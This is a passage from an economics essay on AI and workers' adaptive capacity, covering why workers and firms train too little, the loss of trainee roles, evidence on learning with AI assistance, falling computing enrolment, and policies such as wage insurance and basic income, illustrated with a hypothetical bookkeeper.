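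The equal weights are also chosen rather than estimated. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, argues that the weights should reflect evidence on how much each characteristic protects people. He also suggests a version that includes housing, the main form of saving for many households. He adds that young workers may change occupation more easily, but future earnings make up more of their wealth, so they can lose more in total from a lasting fall in pay.

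A more serious problem is that the index draws on evidence from isolated job losses. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that if AI affects related occupations together, the supply of jobs may matter more than a worker's own characteristics. Fan found that AI tends to affect similar occupations together. The formula accounts for this only through the government's growth forecasts.

### Why workers and firms may train too little

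About half of European employees felt they needed to develop their digital skills, but only about a quarter had trained in them during the previous year. Some people have good reasons not to train. Suppose a course costs $20,000, including lost wages, and raises pay by $2,500 a year. If both work until 65, a 35-year-old who takes it earns an extra $75,000, while a 60-year-old earns an extra $12,500, which is less than the course costs. Low participation among older workers is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a problem.

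Rapid technical change can shorten the time that workers of any age have to benefit from a new skill. If the skill keeps its value for only five years, the 35-year-old also gains just $12,500. This favours short courses. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) recommend them in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, partly because workers may have to retrain again.

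Credit limits are a clearer reason why workers get too little training. A bank can't repossess an accounting course as it could a lorry, so it may refuse a loan even when the course would raise earnings by more than enough to repay it. A clerk without savings then misses training that a richer colleague can pay for.

An employer could pay for a worker's training, but Gary Becker explained in *Human Capital* (1964) why it might not. He distinguished general training, which is useful at many firms, from specific training, which is useful only at the firm that provides it. Suppose a $5,000 course makes a bookkeeper worth $3 an hour more to any employer. In a fully competitive labour market, other firms will offer her the extra $3, and her employer must match them or lose her. Either way, it gets no return on its $5,000. Becker concluded that workers would pay for general training themselves,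 often by accepting lower wages while they learned. Workers who can't afford the lower wages can't pay for training this way.

Yet firms do pay for general training. German employers often spend more on apprentices than the apprentices produce, even though other firms recognise the qualification. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke (1998), in *Why Do Firms Train?*, explained this by dropping the assumption of perfect competition. An employer knows more than its rivals about how good its apprentices are, so rivals bid cautiously for them. If the $5,000 course raises the bookkeeper's output by $3 an hour but her best outside offer by only $1, her employer can keep the other $2 an hour. It recovers the cost after 2,500 hours, or about 15 months of full-time work.

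Firms may still train too little, because they ignore the benefit to whichever employer hires the worker next. A better-known certificate can make this worse, since it helps the bookkeeper get offers from other firms but reduces the $2 her employer keeps. The firm also has little reason to pay for training if it expects software to do the task within 15 months.

### Who trains the beginners?

Much training never appears in a budget because people learn by doing the job, and their routine work often helps to pay for the teaching. Suppose a trainee bookkeeper earns $18 an hour for a 40-hour week, or $720. She spends ten hours learning from a senior colleague and 30 hours processing invoices. If the invoice work is worth $24 an hour to the firm, it also comes to $720, so the firm breaks even, not counting the colleague's time.

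If software cuts the value of her invoice work to $4 an hour, she produces only $120 and the firm loses $600 a week. The firm could accept the loss and hope she stays, but it is simpler to stop hiring trainees. This may be one reason employment of young Americans has fallen in exposed occupations relative to others. Each firm can hope to hire experienced bookkeepers that other firms have trained, but this works only until there are too few of them. Their pay should then rise and make training worthwhile again, but new trainees would take years to become experts.

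The problem also affects people long past their first job. *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 15 million American workers without four-year degrees are in highly exposed jobs. Nearly 11 million of them are in "Gateway" occupations, where workers have historically built skills and moved on to better-paid work. Almost half of the routes from these jobs to better-paid ones are highly exposed, so a receptionist might keep her job but lose the chance to move up from it.

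### Can people learn while AI does the work?

Experiments suggest that AI's effect on learning depends on what people leave to it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during mathematics practice than those without one, but 17% lower on a later test taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, though its users did no better on the test than students who had practised without AI.

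The same can happen to people who already have a trade. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, research for Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and did not finish significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to learn more than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The experiment was also small and covered a single session, so it provides little evidence about the effects over a year at work.

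Evidence from a workplace is more encouraging. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer service agents as their employer introduced AI that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and those who had used the system kept some of the improvement during outages. Unlike the Turkish students, who could just copy the answer, the agents still had to handle every conversation and could compare each suggestion with what they would have written.

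The employer introduced the system gradually, not at random, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment's. The agents had also improved at work that AI may soon do alone. A test without AI measures something useful only if people will need the skill themselves, to do the work or to check it. A bookkeeper who reviews AI's entries probably needs it, because she has to recognise errors.

### Students change course

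People who have not yet chosen a career can often adapt most easily. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of American telephone operators. Automatic exchanges hurt the operators already in the job, but not later generations.

Students now seem to be avoiding computing. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Overall undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links the decline in computing to uncertainty about AI in technology fields.

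The fall also follows a long boom. The number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). That was still nearly twice the 2015 number.

Such responses can overshoot because students choose a degree partly based on today's job market but take about four years to finish it. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Freeman described the resulting cycle among engineers. Suppose a slump cuts starting pay for programmers and 20% fewer students enrol. If demand recovers within four years, employers will compete for an unusually small class of graduates and bid up their pay. The higher pay attracts an unusually large class, which graduates four years later and pushes pay down again. Colleges can add to the cycle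 if they finish expanding a department just as students lose interest.

French technology workers who started during the boom fell behind, while those who started after the bust did not, which is a warning against entering a field when many others do. But demand for programmers may not recover this time. If AI reduces it permanently, a fall of 12% could be too small.

### Five ways to help one bookkeeper

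Suppose a 55-year-old bookkeeper loses a job that paid $50,000, spends six months out of work and then takes one that pays $40,000. She loses $25,000 during the search and $10,000 a year afterwards. The main proposals address different parts of her problem:

| Policy | Problem it addresses | What she might receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training account | She can't afford a course or borrow to pay for it | A few thousand dollars for fees |
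| Sector programme | Many courses don't lead to a job | A place costing about $13,000 |
| Unemployment insurance | She has no pay while she searches | About $12,500 over six months |
| Wage insurance | Her new job pays less | $5,000 a year for two years |
| Basic income | There may not be enough work | $12,000 a year |

The $13,000 is the average cost in the trials Anthropic reviewed, not all of which tested sector programmes. The insurance payments follow American rules, though the wage insurance rule has lapsed. The basic income is assumed to be $1,000 a month.

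**Training accounts** give workers money to spend on courses of their choice. France, for example, has credited a typical full-time worker with €500 a year, up to a total of €5,000. Because the money belongs to the worker, the accounts avoid Becker's problem of employers who won't pay for general skills. The strongest objection is that they cover fees but not lost wages, which are the larger part of the cost. Getting $5,000 for fees doesn't help someone who can't go without $22,000 in wages. People who would have trained anyway can also use the accounts, and workers have to judge for themselves which courses employers value.

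**Sector programmes** leave that judgement to organisations that work with employers. They have the best results of any kind of training, but they have few places and attempts to copy them have often failed. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, has raised $500 million to help workers through the AI transition, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. That would pay for about 38,000 places at $13,000 each, enough for fewer than 1% of the 6.1 million workers Manning and Aguirre classify as vulnerable. Places for all of them would cost $79 billion, though many will never need one.

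Expanding ordinary courses is easier but less promising. *Adjusting to Automation* reports that only 37% of people who trained under Trade Adjustment Assistance found work in the occupation they had trained for. Solon and Gramm argue that past transition programmes did little for workers and raised costs for everyone else. Their objection is reasonable for many courses but too sweeping for the best sector programmes. The United States has also not tried very hard. Dynan and colleagues report that its public spending on training and employment services, as a share of GDP, is less than a fifth of the average for advanced economies.

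Workers can already claim unemployment insurance without proving that AI caused their job loss. In the United States, it generally replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Someone who has to learn a new occupation may need longer. The usual objection to longer benefits is that they reduce the urgency of finding work, but *Resilient by Design* argues that such effects are generally limited and matter less if jobs are scarce.

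A bigger gap, as Equitable Growth points out, is that the system excludes almost everyone looking for a first job, including new graduates. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, many of the people affected will not qualify because they have not lost a job. Wage insurance has the same gap. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) proposes that unions run both jobless benefits and retraining, which might improve the service but would not by itself help people who have never had a job.

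Wage insurance comes closest to insuring the value of a skill. Brainard, Warren and Litan proposed it in *Insuring America’s Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (2005), partly because job-specific skills were losing value faster. Litan has since estimated the cost of a version for AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered a form of wage insurance that paid workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, but the program is closed to anyone who lost a job after June 2022.

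Critics object that wage insurance rewards people for taking a worse job and weakens their reason to train for a better one. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that this problem is small: eligible workers were more likely to find work than ineligible workers, and their long-run earnings were not notably different. A stronger objection is that the payments stop long before workers' earnings recover. If the bookkeeper's pay stays $10,000 lower until she retires at 65, she loses $100,000, and the insurance replaces only a tenth of that.

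Limiting the payments to workers who lost their jobs to AI would also be difficult, because a firm may cut a job for several reasons at once. Dynan and colleagues suggest instead basing eligibility on signs of structural change, such as a mass layoff or a declining occupation.

**Basic income** would reach new graduates and everyone else whom insurance doesn't cover. The strongest objection to it is the cost. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would take $3.2 trillion a year, and much of the money would go to people whose skills are still in demand. Dynan and colleagues consider it only in their most severe scenario, in which AI leaves 6% fewer people in work after 30 years. Many people also want work, not only money. In a survey they cite of 12,000 Americans, 39% would respond to a shortage of human jobs by guaranteeing public ones, while 31% preferred a monthly payment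 to every adult.

Governments could pay for wage insurance or training by taxing everyone, taxing only high earners, or charging employed workers a premium. With a premium, all workers share the risk that their skills will lose value. If 1% of workers lose their jobs each year and claim $5,000 a year for two years, 2% are claiming at any time and the premium is about $100 a worker. If AI raises the yearly share to 5%, claims rise fivefold and fewer workers are left to pay the premium, so it rises to more than $500.
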